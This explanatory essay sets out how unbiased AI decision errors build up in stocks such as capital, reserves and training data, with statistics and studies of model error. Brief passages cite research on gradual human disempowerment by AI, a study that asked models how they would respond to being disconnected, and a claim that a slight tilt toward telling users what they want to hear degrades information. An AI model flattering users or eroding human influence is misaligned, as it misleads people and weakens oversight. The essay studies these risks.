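# Why AI errors that average zero can still add up: flows, stocks and path dependence

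## Stocks, flows and errors that average zero

A flow is a quantity that people count per period and then use up, such as the number of staff a shop has on duty this week. A stock is a quantity that carries over from one period to the next, such as a bank balance, and flows raise or lower it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make decisions that affect both, and some of those decisions are wrong. An error in a flow ends with its period, but an error in a stock stays in the total until something removes it, even when errors are too high as often as they are too low.

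Suppose that each week a shop owner has an AI system decide how many staff to have on duty and how much of the profit to reinvest in shelving, equipment and a wider range of goods. The right answers are always ten staff and £500 out of a weekly profit of £1,000. The system misses both by a fifth, at random, and is as likely to be too high as too low. So the shop has eight or twelve people on duty, and it reinvests £400 or £600.

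In a week with eight staff, customers queue and some leave without buying anything. The next week, the shop again needs ten staff, and the system picks a new number that doesn't depend on the previous week's eight.

If the system reinvests £400 one week instead of £500, the shop ends that week with £100 less in equipment and goods. Even if the system reinvests exactly £500 the next week, the shop will still be £100 behind, because the new money is added to a total that was already short. Only reinvesting more than £500 closes the gap, and a coin is no more likely to produce an overshoot after a shortfall than before one.

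The staffing mistake doesn't affect next week's staffing, but it does lower a stock, the shop's bank balance, because the customers who left didn't spend their money there. A decision can be a flow itself and still feed a stock, so whether an error persists depends on which quantity is being tracked.

### Bias, noise and spread

The system's errors in both jobs are zero-mean, which means they are too high as often as too low, so they average zero in the long run. Most real errors are a mixture, which statisticians split into bias and noise. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Olivier Sibony, Kahneman defines bias as "the average error in judgments" and noise as "the variability of error". Sibony gives the example of a group of people guessing how long it will take to redo a kitchen. They all guess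 too low, which is bias, and no two of them give the same figure, which is noise.

Below, b is the bias, the part of an error that has the same sign and size every time, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise, the part that varies from decision to decision. A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. For the shop's reinvestment, b is zero and σ is £100. If the system instead put in £380 or £580, σ would still be £100 but b would be −£20, and the expected shortfall after 100 weeks would be £2,000. Nobody disputes that bias accumulates, so the argument is about noise.

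An algorithm that always gives the same answer to the same case can still be noisy in the sense used here, because a shop's figures change from week to week. Its estimate can be £100 too high one week and £100 too low the next. Sibony also says in the interview that algorithms eliminate noise, since a machine returns the same judgment as long as nobody changes it. He is right about the kind of noise he and Kahneman have in mind, which is variation in judgments of the same case, as when two judges give the same defendant different sentences.

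The remaining quantity, the spread, is the standard deviation of a stock's error across possible histories. After one week the shop is £100 over or £100 under, so the spread is £100. After four weeks there are sixteen equally likely sequences of highs and lows. Six leave the shop with no error, eight leave it £200 out (four over and four under), and two leave it £400 out, so the spread is £200.

A process is path dependent if its later state depends on the order and outcome of early events. The shop as described is only partly path dependent, because its total depends on which errors occurred but not on their order. A shortfall in week one and an overshoot in week ten would still cancel if the overshoot came first. Order starts to matter if better equipment raises the shop's earnings and so gives it more to reinvest, because after an early shortfall the shop also loses the growth that the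 missing investment would have produced.

### Two claims inside "it averages out"

People who say that errors average out may mean that the average error tends to zero as decisions accumulate, or that the total error does. Unbiased noise makes only the first claim true. In the shop, for example, the average error tends to zero but the total error does not.

Suppose that after 100 weeks the system has overshot 55 times and undershot 45 times. This is one standard deviation from an even split, which is ordinary luck for a fair coin. The ten surplus overshoots have left the shop £1,000 over, an average error of £10 a week. After 400 weeks, a result one standard deviation from even would be 210 overshoots and 190 undershoots. The share of overshoots has fallen from 55% to 52.5%, but the surplus has grown from ten to twenty. The total error has therefore doubled to £2,000, while the average has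 halved to £5 a week.

The average error shrinks even as the total error grows, because the average is the total divided by the number of weeks, and the total grows only with the square root of that number. An auditor who judged the system by its average error would correctly see that average improve year after year, but dividing the total by 400 weeks doesn't change how many pounds are in the shop. For staffing, the average is the right measure, because surplus staff don't accumulate from week to week.

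The expected error of the stock is zero after one week, after four and after 400, so nobody can forecast from this whether the shop will end up with too little equipment or too much. Across the sixteen four-week histories, the gaps sum to zero, and the most likely outcome is no gap. But the range of possible gaps grows over time.

A wider range of errors is harmful here because gaps in both directions hurt the shop. £500 was by assumption the right amount, so with too little the shop loses trade, and with too much the owner runs short of cash for the rent. The expected harm therefore rises with the spread, even though the expected error stays at zero. The expected harm would also be zero if being £1,000 over did the shop exactly as much good as being £1,000 under did it damage. The effect of the spread also depends on whether someone is responsible for one shop or many. The owner of a thousand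 such shops, each with its own independent errors, would find the chain close to plan when averaged over its branches, but any one branch could still be far from its plan.

### How educated people misread accumulation

The slip from "the average error vanishes" to "the total error vanishes" resembles a mistake that psychologists have studied directly. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, gave people problems with one stock, one inflow and one outflow. Such a stock works like the water in a bathtub, which rises when the tap runs faster than the drain and falls when it runs slower. If S is the stock, I the inflow and O the outflow in period t, then

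S(t) = S(t−1) + I(t) − O(t).

In the basic task, participants saw a graph with two lines, one showing the number of people entering a department store in each of 30 minutes and the other showing the number leaving. Two questions were about the flows (when the most people entered and when the most left), and two were about the stock (when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were). The stock questions need no arithmetic. Up to minute 13, more people enter than leave, and after that more leave than enter, so the store is fullest where the lines cross. The excess of leavers after minute 13 is visibly larger than the excess of arrivals before it, so the store is emptiest at the end.

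The first participants were 173 students in a graduate course at the MIT Sloan School of Management. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They could read the graph, since 96% and 95% answered the questions about the flows correctly, but only 44% and 31% answered the questions about the stock correctly. The most common wrong answer to "when were the most people in the store?" was minute 8, when the store was filling fastest.

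Cronin and colleagues then changed the task in ways that should have helped if the difficulty came from the graph, the amount of data, the unfamiliar setting or a lack of effort.

| Participants | Version of the task | Correct: stock at its highest | Correct: stock at its lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 graduate students, MIT course | 30-minute line graph | 44% | 31% |
| 264 graduate students, later term of the same course | 12 minutes of data, as a graph, table or text | 56% | 46% |
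| 47 undergraduates, Carnegie Mellon | Store, bathtub, or distance between two cars | 28% | 26% |
| 32 undergraduates, George Mason | Free to leave early once all answers were right (first attempt) | 16% | 13% |
| 37 undergraduates, George Mason | After a practice exercise in adding up a stock | 27% | 38% |

The rows come from different universities, so comparing them reveals little about which version is easiest. Within each experiment, most changes made no significant difference, although the practice exercise helped somewhat. The figures for comparable students without it were 8% and 16%. Telling people they were wrong worked slowly. The George Mason students who could leave early needed an average of 4.6 attempts to get both stock questions right, and some were still failing when their hour ran out.

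The most telling error came in the practice exercise. Ten people enter an empty store every minute and five leave, for five minutes, and the participant writes down how many are inside after each minute. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen of the 37 participants got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, mistaking the net flow for the stock.

In a last experiment, 282 students from the MIT course drew the path of the stock. Only 54% drew the right shape, and 71% of the wrong drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock looks like the flow that feeds it. They give the example of the US national debt, which keeps rising when the deficit falls and shrinks only when the government runs a surplus.

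These experiments make it likely that people misjudge accumulated noise, but they do not show it, because none of the tasks contained random errors and all the participants were students. A stream of zero-mean errors hovers around zero, so someone who expects a stock to look like its flow will expect the accumulated error to hover around zero too.

### Why the question arises for AI

AI systems are taking over decisions that feed stocks, and some researchers expect harm to build up through those decisions without any dramatic failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this case most fully. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without human work and thought, so they have had to keep people fed, educated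 and more or less willing. As AI replaces that work and thought, both reasons weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' consent less, much as states funded by oil revenue do now. Weakness in one system then spreads to others, as when firms use their economic power to change the law. The paper warns that "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts" could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

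Much of what Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over resembles the shop's second job more than its first. They mention hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers in firms, and drafting and interpreting legislation, and perhaps deciding cases, in government. In culture, they point out that AI-made text and images end up in the data developers use to train later systems. A firm's capital, a body of law and a store of training data all carry over from year to year.

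Their argument, however, depends on competition rather than random error. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and this pressure always pushes in the same direction, so it is closer to bias than to noise. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic commentary, the scenario does not require AI systems to be misaligned (to pursue aims their makers did not intend), to disobey or to collude. A sceptical commentary, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes much of this and adds that a gradual problem leaves people time to understand it and respond. That objection concerns correction, so it could hold even if uncorrected errors accumulate without limit.

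Another common reply, which sounds more decisive, is that AI systems make many small mistakes that cancel out because they are unsystematic. This assumes both that AI errors favour no side and that such errors cancel. There are reasons to doubt the first claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on what developers should align AI to, argues that even a 1% tilt towards telling users what they want to hear would measurably reduce the supply of accurate information across a population. Institutions that share a model may also share its mistakes, and shared mistakes do not offset one another across institutions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces this worry to earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture".

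Those doubts are about the facts of AI error, and a defender of the reply can answer them with better-built systems. The claim under test here is that errors cancel if they average zero. Even if developers had removed every bias and each error were independent of the last, errors that cancel in a weekly staff rota might not cancel in an investment budget, a body of case law or a set of training data.

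## Why the same noise cancels in a flow and spreads in a stock

Take a system that makes n decisions, with errors e1, e2 and so on up to en. Each error averages zero and has standard deviation σ, and the errors are independent, so knowing one of them is no help in guessing another. To find how far their total typically lies from zero, start by squaring it. For two errors,

(e1 + e2)² = e1² + e2² + 2·e1·e2.

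Each error averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, so e1² and e2² each average σ². The last term averages zero, because e2 averages zero whatever e1 is. So the squared total averages 2σ². Each further error adds another σ² and more cross terms that average zero. After n decisions the squared total averages nσ², and the spread is the square root of that, σ√n.

The average error is the total divided by n, so its standard deviation is σ√n / n, or σ/√n. With σ = 1 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.1 for the average and 10 for the total. For the shop's reinvestment, where σ is £100, σ√n gives a standard deviation of £200 after four weeks, which matches the result from counting the sixteen histories, and £1,000 after 100 weeks.

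Errors partly cancel in a stock too. If a hundred weekly errors of £100 were all in the same direction, the shop would end up £10,000 out. Independent errors typically leave it about £1,000 out, so nine-tenths of the possible error has cancelled. After 10,000 weeks, 99% will typically have cancelled, but the remaining 1% will be about £10,000.

Bias grows faster than noise. After n decisions, a bias of b has added nb to the total, which overtakes the noise once n passes (σ/b)². With a bias of £20 a week and noise of £100, that takes 25 weeks, by which point each has reached £500. With a bias of £1 a week, it would take 10,000 weeks, or 192 years. Over any realistic period, noise is the main problem only for a system whose bias is already small, which is the kind people mean when they say a system's errors cancel.

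This assumes the errors are independent. If they tend to share a sign, the cross terms no longer average zero and the total spreads faster than √n.

### Noise in a gyroscope

The same arithmetic limits how long an aircraft or submarine can navigate without outside help. In inertial navigation, a computer works out a vehicle's position from a known starting point and the vehicle's own motion sensors. One sensor, the rate gyroscope, measures how fast the vehicle is turning, which is a flow. The computer multiplies each reading by the time since the previous one and adds the result to a running total. That total is a stock, and the computer uses it as its estimate of the direction the vehicle is pointing.

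Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, derives what noise in the rate does to the angle. Tiny disturbances inside the sensor push each reading too high or too low by an amount that averages zero and has nothing to do with the amount before. Engineers call this white noise. If a reading arrives every δt seconds, the angle after t seconds contains t/δt errors, each multiplied by δt, and the √n rule gives

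spread of the angle = σ·√(δt·t).

The error in the angle is a random walk, which means it changes each period by an independent zero-mean step, and each step has a permanent effect.

Manufacturers print the speed of this walk on their specification sheets. The Honeywell GG5300, a small silicon gyroscope, is rated at 0.2° after one hour. Woodman calculates that this becomes 0.28° after two hours, and by the same rule it reaches 2° after a hundred. Honeywell's GG1320AN, a larger laser gyroscope, is rated at 0.0035° after one hour, so noise alone would take about 136 days to produce the error that the GG5300 has after an hour. A better sensor slows the walk, but the error still grows with the square root of time.

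A constant bias in the reading is worse, because it makes the angle drift in proportion to time, but Woodman points out that it is easy to remove. An engineer keeps the gyroscope still and averages its output for a long time, which shrinks the noise until only the bias is left. The engineer then subtracts that average from every later reading. The noise in those readings remains, because nobody knows the next error in advance, so Woodman treats the noise figure as a lower bound on the uncertainty in the angle. A developer who measured an AI system's average error could subtract it in the same way, but the unpredictable errors would remain.

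The error grows faster when one stock feeds another. The navigation computer uses the angle to separate gravity from the vehicle's acceleration, so a small error in the angle makes it count a little of gravity as acceleration. It then adds up acceleration to get speed, and speed to get position. In Woodman's example system, the average error in position passed 150 metres after 60 seconds. In his simulations, white noise in the gyroscopes was the largest single contributor.

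Errors grow so quickly in such a chain because the second stock counts early errors many times. With σ = 1 and 100 periods again, the running total of the errors has a spread of 10. A second stock that adds up that running total counts the first error 100 times, the second 99 times and so on, so its spread is about 582. The shop has such a chain if a shortfall in equipment reduces its takings in every later week, because the bank balance then adds up an error that is itself a sum of earlier errors.

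Woodman also tested adding magnetometers, which sense the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and give the computer an outside reference for the angle. This cut the average error after 60 seconds to about 5 metres. The gyroscopes were as noisy as before, but less of each old error remained.

### Retention

How much of an old error survives is the only thing that separates a flow from a stock in this arithmetic. One formula covers both:

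error(t) = a · error(t−1) + new error.

Here a is the retention, the share of a stock's error that carries over into the next period. When a = 0, no error carries over, as in the staff rota. When a = 1, all of it does, and the accumulated error follows a random walk, as in the shop's total reinvestment.

Between these two values, an error made k periods ago has shrunk to aᵏ of its original size. The squared error of the stock therefore averages

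σ² · (1 + a² + a⁴ + a⁶ + …).

The series in brackets has one term for each period so far. If a is below 1, its sum rises toward 1/(1−a²), so the spread rises and then levels off at σ/√(1−a²). The half-life, the number of periods until half of an error is left, is log(0.5)/log(a).

| Retention (a) | Half-life in periods | Spread after 10 periods | Spread after 100 | Spread after 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
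| 0 | gone at once | 1σ | 1σ | 1σ | 1σ |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.2σ | 2.3σ | 2.3σ | 2.3σ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 3.0σ | 6.6σ | 7.1σ | 7.1σ |
| 0.999 | 693 | 3.1σ | 9.5σ | 20.8σ | 22.4σ |
| 1 | never | 3.2σ | 10σ | 31.6σ | none |

A stock that loses a tenth of its error each period stays close to its correct value. One that loses only a hundredth still stays within a modest range, because making the loss ten times smaller raises the ceiling on the error only about threefold. So anyone who claims that errors in a stock will grow without limit is claiming that its retention is 1, or so close to 1 that the error won't reach its ceiling in the time that matters.

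After ten periods, a stock with a retention of 0.99 has nearly the same spread as one with a retention of 1, and the two separate clearly only over a time comparable to the half-life. Woodman describes a similar case, the slowly wandering bias of a gyroscope. Engineers usually model this bias as a random walk, which is a good approximation only over short periods, because a true random walk would eventually take the bias arbitrarily far, while the actual bias stays within some range.

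You can't tell a quantity's retention from its name. Equipment is called a stock, but its retention is below 1 because it wears out. If the shop's equipment loses a tenth of its value each year, a £100 shortfall becomes a £90 shortfall after a year, because the missing shelves would have lost a tenth of their value too. That is a weekly retention of about 0.998, and the spread levels off near £1,570. If nothing wore out, the spread would pass that figure in under five years and keep growing.

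A staff rota can behave like a stock, even though it sounds like a pure flow. If the AI system drafts each rota by editing the previous one and corrects only a tenth of whatever was wrong with it, the rota has a retention of 0.9, and the errors from a bad week linger for a month or two. For any stock, it is important to check how much of last period's error remains, which may depend on working habits that aren't obvious from the stock's name.

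Review and expiry lower retention. Self-reinforcement raises it, as when early ratings shape later ones. This can make an old error grow even if the system makes no new errors.

### When the stock outgrows its errors

Even a growing spread may not matter, because its importance depends on the size of the stock. A spread of £10,000 would ruin a corner shop but be trivial for a supermarket chain. Many stocks also grow faster than their errors, so the errors shrink relative to the stock.

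Suppose a stock grows by 5 units a period and each addition has noise of σ = 1. After 100 periods the stock is about 500 and the spread is 10, which is 2% of it. After 10,000 periods the stock is about 50,000 and the spread is 100, or 0.2%. In general the error as a share of the stock is

σ√n / 5n = σ / (5√n),

which shrinks in the same way as the average error. In fact it is the average error, divided by 5. For a stock that grows steadily, the people who say that errors average out are right about the percentage, and the percentage is often what counts.

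These numbers fit the shop exactly, because it should add £500 a week and its noise is £100. After 100 weeks it has put about £50,000 into equipment and goods, and that total is typically off by £1,000, or 2%. The error is still small after allowing for wear. If the equipment loses a tenth of its value each year, its value settles at about £247,000, with a spread of £1,570, or 0.6%. The owner could ignore the system's errors if they affected only this stock.

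Accumulated noise still matters in some stocks, such as those whose errors scale with their size. If a system misjudges by some percentage of all the capital it manages, growth makes the errors larger instead of diluting them.

Other stocks, such as the shop's cash reserve, don't grow. Say the owner keeps £2,000 in the bank, and on average the money coming in equals the money going out. The reserve falls by £100 whenever the system reinvests £100 too much, and rises by £100 whenever it reinvests £100 too little. After 400 weeks the spread is £2,000, as large as the reserve itself, so the errors can empty it. The equipment receives the same errors with opposite signs, but a spread of that size hardly shows there.

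Whether old errors fade depends on why the stock stays level. If its old parts wear out as fast as new ones arrive, its retention is below 1 and old errors wear out too. The reserve stays level because payments in and out happen to balance, which doesn't remove old errors.

The reserve also has a threshold at zero, where the owner can't pay the rent, whatever the equipment is worth. The chance that the reserve hits zero at some time in 400 weeks is about 32%, nearly twice the chance that it is at or below zero in the final week. The difference comes from histories in which the reserve hits zero and then recovers. These are as common as histories in which it hits zero and finishes lower, because once it is at zero, it is equally likely to end up above or below. If the shop closes the first time it can't pay, those recoveries never happen.

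An aircraft's heading doesn't grow, and its absolute error determines where the aircraft ends up. Over a flight of 1,000 kilometres, a heading that is 1° out takes the aircraft about 17 kilometres to one side, however many degrees the aircraft has turned through along the way.

Growth also drops out when people compare two stocks with each other. Suppose two rival firms' capital grows by the same 5 units a period, each with its own independent noise. The difference between them has no growth and is a random walk, with a spread √2 times as large as either firm's. After 10,000 periods each firm has about 50,000 units and the typical gap between them is 141, which is less than 0.3%. But if a bank lends only to the larger firm, or a buyer always picks the supplier at the top of a list, noise alone decides which firm gets the business.

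### How long one side stays ahead

Many people would expect the lead between two equal rivals to change hands often, with each ahead about half the time. A result called the arcsine law shows that this is the least likely outcome. For a long random walk with no bias, the chance that one chosen side leads for less than a fraction x of the time is close to

(2/π) · arcsin(√x).

Putting in x = 0.1 gives 0.205, so the chosen rival has about a 20% chance of leading for less than a tenth of the time. The other rival has the same chance, so there is a 41% chance that one of them leads for at least 90% of the period. The chance that one of them leads for at least 99% of it is about 13%, the same as the chance that each leads for between 40% and 60% of it.

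The pattern already appears in the sixteen possible histories of the shop's first four weeks. If we plot the shop's total error as a line that moves up or down each week, the line spends all four weeks above zero in six histories, all four below zero in another six, and two weeks on each side in only four.

LibreTexts' *Arc Sine Laws*, a textbook chapter, states that half of all long random walks never return to zero in the second half of their length. A firm that is ahead of an equal rival after five years therefore has an even chance of staying ahead throughout the next five.

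This happens because a random walk covers distance slowly. Its spread grows with the square root of time, so a walk 10 steps from zero takes on the order of 100 steps to return, and one 100 steps away takes on the order of 10,000. A few long stretches away from zero therefore take up most of the time.

This makes unbiased noise easy to mistake for bias. Over ten years, an AI system with no bias has a 41% chance of leaving a cash reserve on the same side of its planned level for at least nine years in total. An owner who saw the reserve below plan for that long would probably conclude that the system overspends. The size of the gap is better evidence than its duration. After ten years of weekly decisions, noise of £100 gives a spread of about £2,300, whereas a bias of £20 a week moves the reserve by £10,400. To use this test, the owner has to know how noisy the system is and where the reserve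 should have been, which are given in the shop example but may both be unknown in a real business.

The arcsine law applies when retention is 1. If retention is lower and the record covers many half-lives, the error crosses zero often and spends close to half the time on each side.

### Trends and cycles made by addition

Even with lower retention, noise can still form patterns. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky showed this in a paper he published in Russian in 1927. The revised English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937, in the journal's spelling of his name), starts with a series that has no pattern, the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery. It then replaces each digit with the sum of ten consecutive digits, so each random cause counts in full for ten periods and then drops out completely.

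Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so they have a correlation of 0.9, while sums ten or more places apart share none. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities move in perfect step, −1 that they move in exactly opposite directions, and 0 that there is no straight-line relation between them.) The spread of the sums never exceeds √10 (about 3.2) times that of a single digit, yet the sums rise and fall in waves. Slutsky plotted a stretch of them beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two lines look alike.

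He also compared them by measurement. He summed in tens a second time to get a smoother series, then recorded how long each of its 83 rises and falls lasted. The standard deviation of their lengths was 48.6% of the mean. The economist Wesley Mitchell had found 47.0% for 93 business cycles in twelve countries outside England. The two figures are close partly because of which small ripples Slutsky chose to exclude before measuring. The resemblance also shows only that summing random numbers can produce such waves, which doesn't establish that chance produced the English ones.

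Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, separates a "real" interpretation of Slutsky's paper from a "statistical" one. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky*, a popular account, includes both. It describes the waves as the product of calculations like those economists used to reveal trends in their data, which is a warning about method, and adds that a similar process might be at work in the economy itself. Both interpretations apply to accumulated AI errors. The errors can really move a stock up and down, and an analyst who looks for a cause of each upswing will be looking for something that doesn't exist.

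Slutsky called an earlier paper by the British statistician Udny Yule remarkable and close to his own theme. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926), which was Yule's presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, concerns a puzzle that had bothered him for years. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. The correlation between them across the 46 years was 0.9512. By the usual test, the odds against such a figure arising by chance were many millions to one, yet Yule thought it absurd to suppose that church weddings and deaths were related.

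He traced the trouble to the test's assumption that each year's figure is independent of the previous year's. To see what happens when that assumption fails, he took 60 samples of ten random numbers each. In samples whose first number was above the sample's average, the other nine showed no trend. In theory, for every unit the first number is above the sample's average, each of the others is on average 0.11 units below it, and his results scattered around that figure.

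Yule then did the same with series made by successive addition, in which each term was the previous term plus a new random number. These samples tended to slope. When the first term was one unit above the sample's average, the later terms were expected to fall steadily to 0.58 below it, and his samples ended at 0.62 below. Because of these slopes, two samples from unconnected series will tend to show a strong correlation, positive if they slope the same way and negative if they slope in opposite ways. When Yule added up the series a second time, the slope became so clear that he thought a few samples were enough to show it.

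A full proof took about ninety years. In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (2017), Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated that the correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. In their simulations of 10,000-step walks, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For 10,000 pairs of independent observations, the formula Yule was criticising gives a standard deviation of 0.01.

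Collecting more data doesn't help for processes like the random walk, because *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) notes that the distribution of this correlation stays the same however long the observation lasts. The correlation does settle around zero as the record gets longer when both series follow the retention formula with a below 1, the case covered in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023).

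Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, traces the problem from Yule, through a 1974 discussion by Granger and Newbold, to Phillips, who worked out the limiting distributions in 1986. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds the same effect in distance correlation, a statistic that can detect relationships of any shape and whose true value is zero only when two quantities are independent. The paper cites a simulation of 1,000 pairs of unrelated walks, each 500 steps long, in which distance correlation was also substantial.

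Two AI systems can seem to make the same mistakes even when their errors are independent. If two firms use different systems to decide how much stock to order, their warehouses may drift away from their proper levels together for several years. With high retention and independent errors, a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 between the two gaps would be unremarkable, so it would not show that the systems share a flaw. A better test is to compare the errors order by order, before they add up. Ernst and colleagues point out that the correlation between the individual steps of two independent walks goes to zero as the number of steps increases, so a correlation that persists between the individual errors is evidence of a shared mistake.

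## Whether AI errors average zero, and how independent they are

The arithmetic so far assumes that an AI system's errors average zero and that one error doesn't help predict the next. Several research groups have measured how well real systems fit those assumptions. Most used exam questions, coding tasks or data analyses, where nothing carries over from one answer to the next, so applying their results to a stock takes some further arithmetic.

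### How much of the error is noise

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made the most direct attempt to separate bias from noise. They studied large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They put each question to a model at least 30 times, with a different random seed each time, and split the error on that question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

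Here the bias is the model's average error on that question, and the variance is σ², the square of the noise's standard deviation. If the right figure is £500 and a model answers £480 half the time and £540 the other half, its average is £510, so bias² is 100 and the variance is 900. Variance then makes up 90% of the error, and this percentage is the paper's main measure. It would be 0% for a model that made the same mistake every time and 100% for a model whose answers scattered evenly around the right one. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula for probabilities, which is interpreted the same way.

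The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. The tasks included answering hard science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench). The researchers also asked questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected, and trained small models of their own on a toy problem.

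Across these tasks, errors became more scattered when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions make models reason for longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into halves with longer and shorter reasoning. The longer half was about as accurate, but variance made up a clearly larger share of its error. The extra scatter could still come from the question, because a short argument may lead to only one or two plausible answers while a long one can lead to several.

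The effect of model size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions and the same or a larger share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. On the toy problem, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini to the same GPQA question, the variance fell as 1/E and the bias didn't change. They also remark that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that an AI system acting in the world often can't retry. So a long task can itself be a stock of errors, with a retention close to 1.

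The sharpest published criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post. Its author objects that variance can make up nearly all of the error even in a model that hardly errs, such as one with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The author also thinks the results on model size are mixed at best, because larger models were no more scattered than smaller ones in most experiments. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", and the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence".

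That dispute is mainly about whether very capable AI systems would pursue goals of their own. The critic doesn't contest the finding on task length, which matters more for how errors accumulate.

### Scattered errors can all do damage in the same direction

Even when variance makes up a high share of a model's error, the errors may not cancel, because a model can answer inconsistently and still change a stock in the same direction every time.

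Errors that are mostly variance don't necessarily average zero. On SWE-bench, for example, each attempted repair has to pass a set of tests, and Hägele and colleagues scored a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose an AI coding agent passes each test in nine attempts out of ten, and which tests it fails varies at random. Its average score on a test is 0.9 and the target is 1, so bias² is 0.1² = 0.01, while the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Variance therefore makes up 90% of the error, yet every error is a failed test, and no attempt can score above 1 to offset an earlier failure. If a project accepts 100 such repairs with ten tests each, it accumulates about 100 failed tests.

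For tests like these, variance's share of the error equals the pass rate. If an agent's pass rate rose from 90% to 99%, variance's share of its error would also rise to 99%, but every error would still be a failure.

Squaring makes a bias of 0.1 look like 0.01, but a stock accumulates the full 0.1 with each decision. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports the probabilities that three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave for 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known. All three leaned towards "yes", by 0.12, 0.07 and 0.14 respectively. GPT-4o's squared bias was 0.014, or 8% of its average squared error of 0.183. Judged by that share, its errors are nearly all noise, some of which comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves. But in a running total, bias overtakes noise after (σ/b)² decisions, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and b is the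 bias. That is only about 12 questions for GPT-4o, 8 for Gemini and 31 for Claude.

A modest bias in one direction can be hard to tell from noise in a test, yet still accumulate in a stock. The forecasting study is a single-author preprint, and newer models may be less biased.

Nobody seems to have repeated Hägele and colleagues' split on late-2026 models, but other tests offer related evidence. In *NIBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on brain-imaging research, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same overall accuracy but different tendencies. Opus 5.5 was too certain in 18 judgments and too cautious in 11. A coin tossed 29 times often lands that unevenly, so these errors may have no overall lean. But they weren't all random, since Opus 5.5 reached the same unsupported verdict on one claim in all three runs. In one of those runs, it relied on 94% of its alternative analyses being statistically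 significant, although they all reused the same participants and so weren't independent evidence.

Run-to-run noise also remains. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, a score that combines consistency between runs, robustness to small changes and well-judged confidence.

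### A quirk whose sign depends on the case

An error can repeat every time for one user and still average zero over all users. Suppose the shop belongs to a chain, and the AI system gives too much weight to summer takings when it decides how much to reinvest. It reinvests £10 a week too much in seaside towns, where summer is busy, and £10 a week too little in university towns, where summer is quiet. If the chain has equal numbers of both, the average error is zero and an auditor who pools all the branches finds no bias, even though each branch's error is the same every week.

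A quirk of this kind has no bias across all the cases that users bring to a model, but it is a constant bias within the range of cases that one firm, court or person brings.

AI agents that analyse data can share habits that go with higher estimates than humans' on one question and lower ones on another. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 six hypotheses about European share-index futures that 164 human research teams had already tested. The paper breaks down the agents' choices for two of these. On both, the agents always used the same type of statistical model and never adjusted for extreme values, while the humans split between several types of model. The agents' median estimate of the yearly change was higher than the human one for market efficiency (−0.2% against −1.1%) but lower for clients' share of trading (−3.7% against −3.3%).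 The human median isn't necessarily right. The paper shows that some popular human choices push estimates too low, so part of the difference may be an improvement.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a similar experiment with 150 agents (100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6), using ten years of trades in an American share fund. The middle half of the agents' estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points, but 95% of the variance came from whether they counted volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points.

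Gao and Xiao also found that each model had stable preferences, so much of the disagreement was between the two models. An observer of all 150 agents would see scatter, but a firm using only one model would keep getting that model's preference. The quirk here varies between models rather than between users, as it does in the seaside example, but its effects accumulate in the same way.

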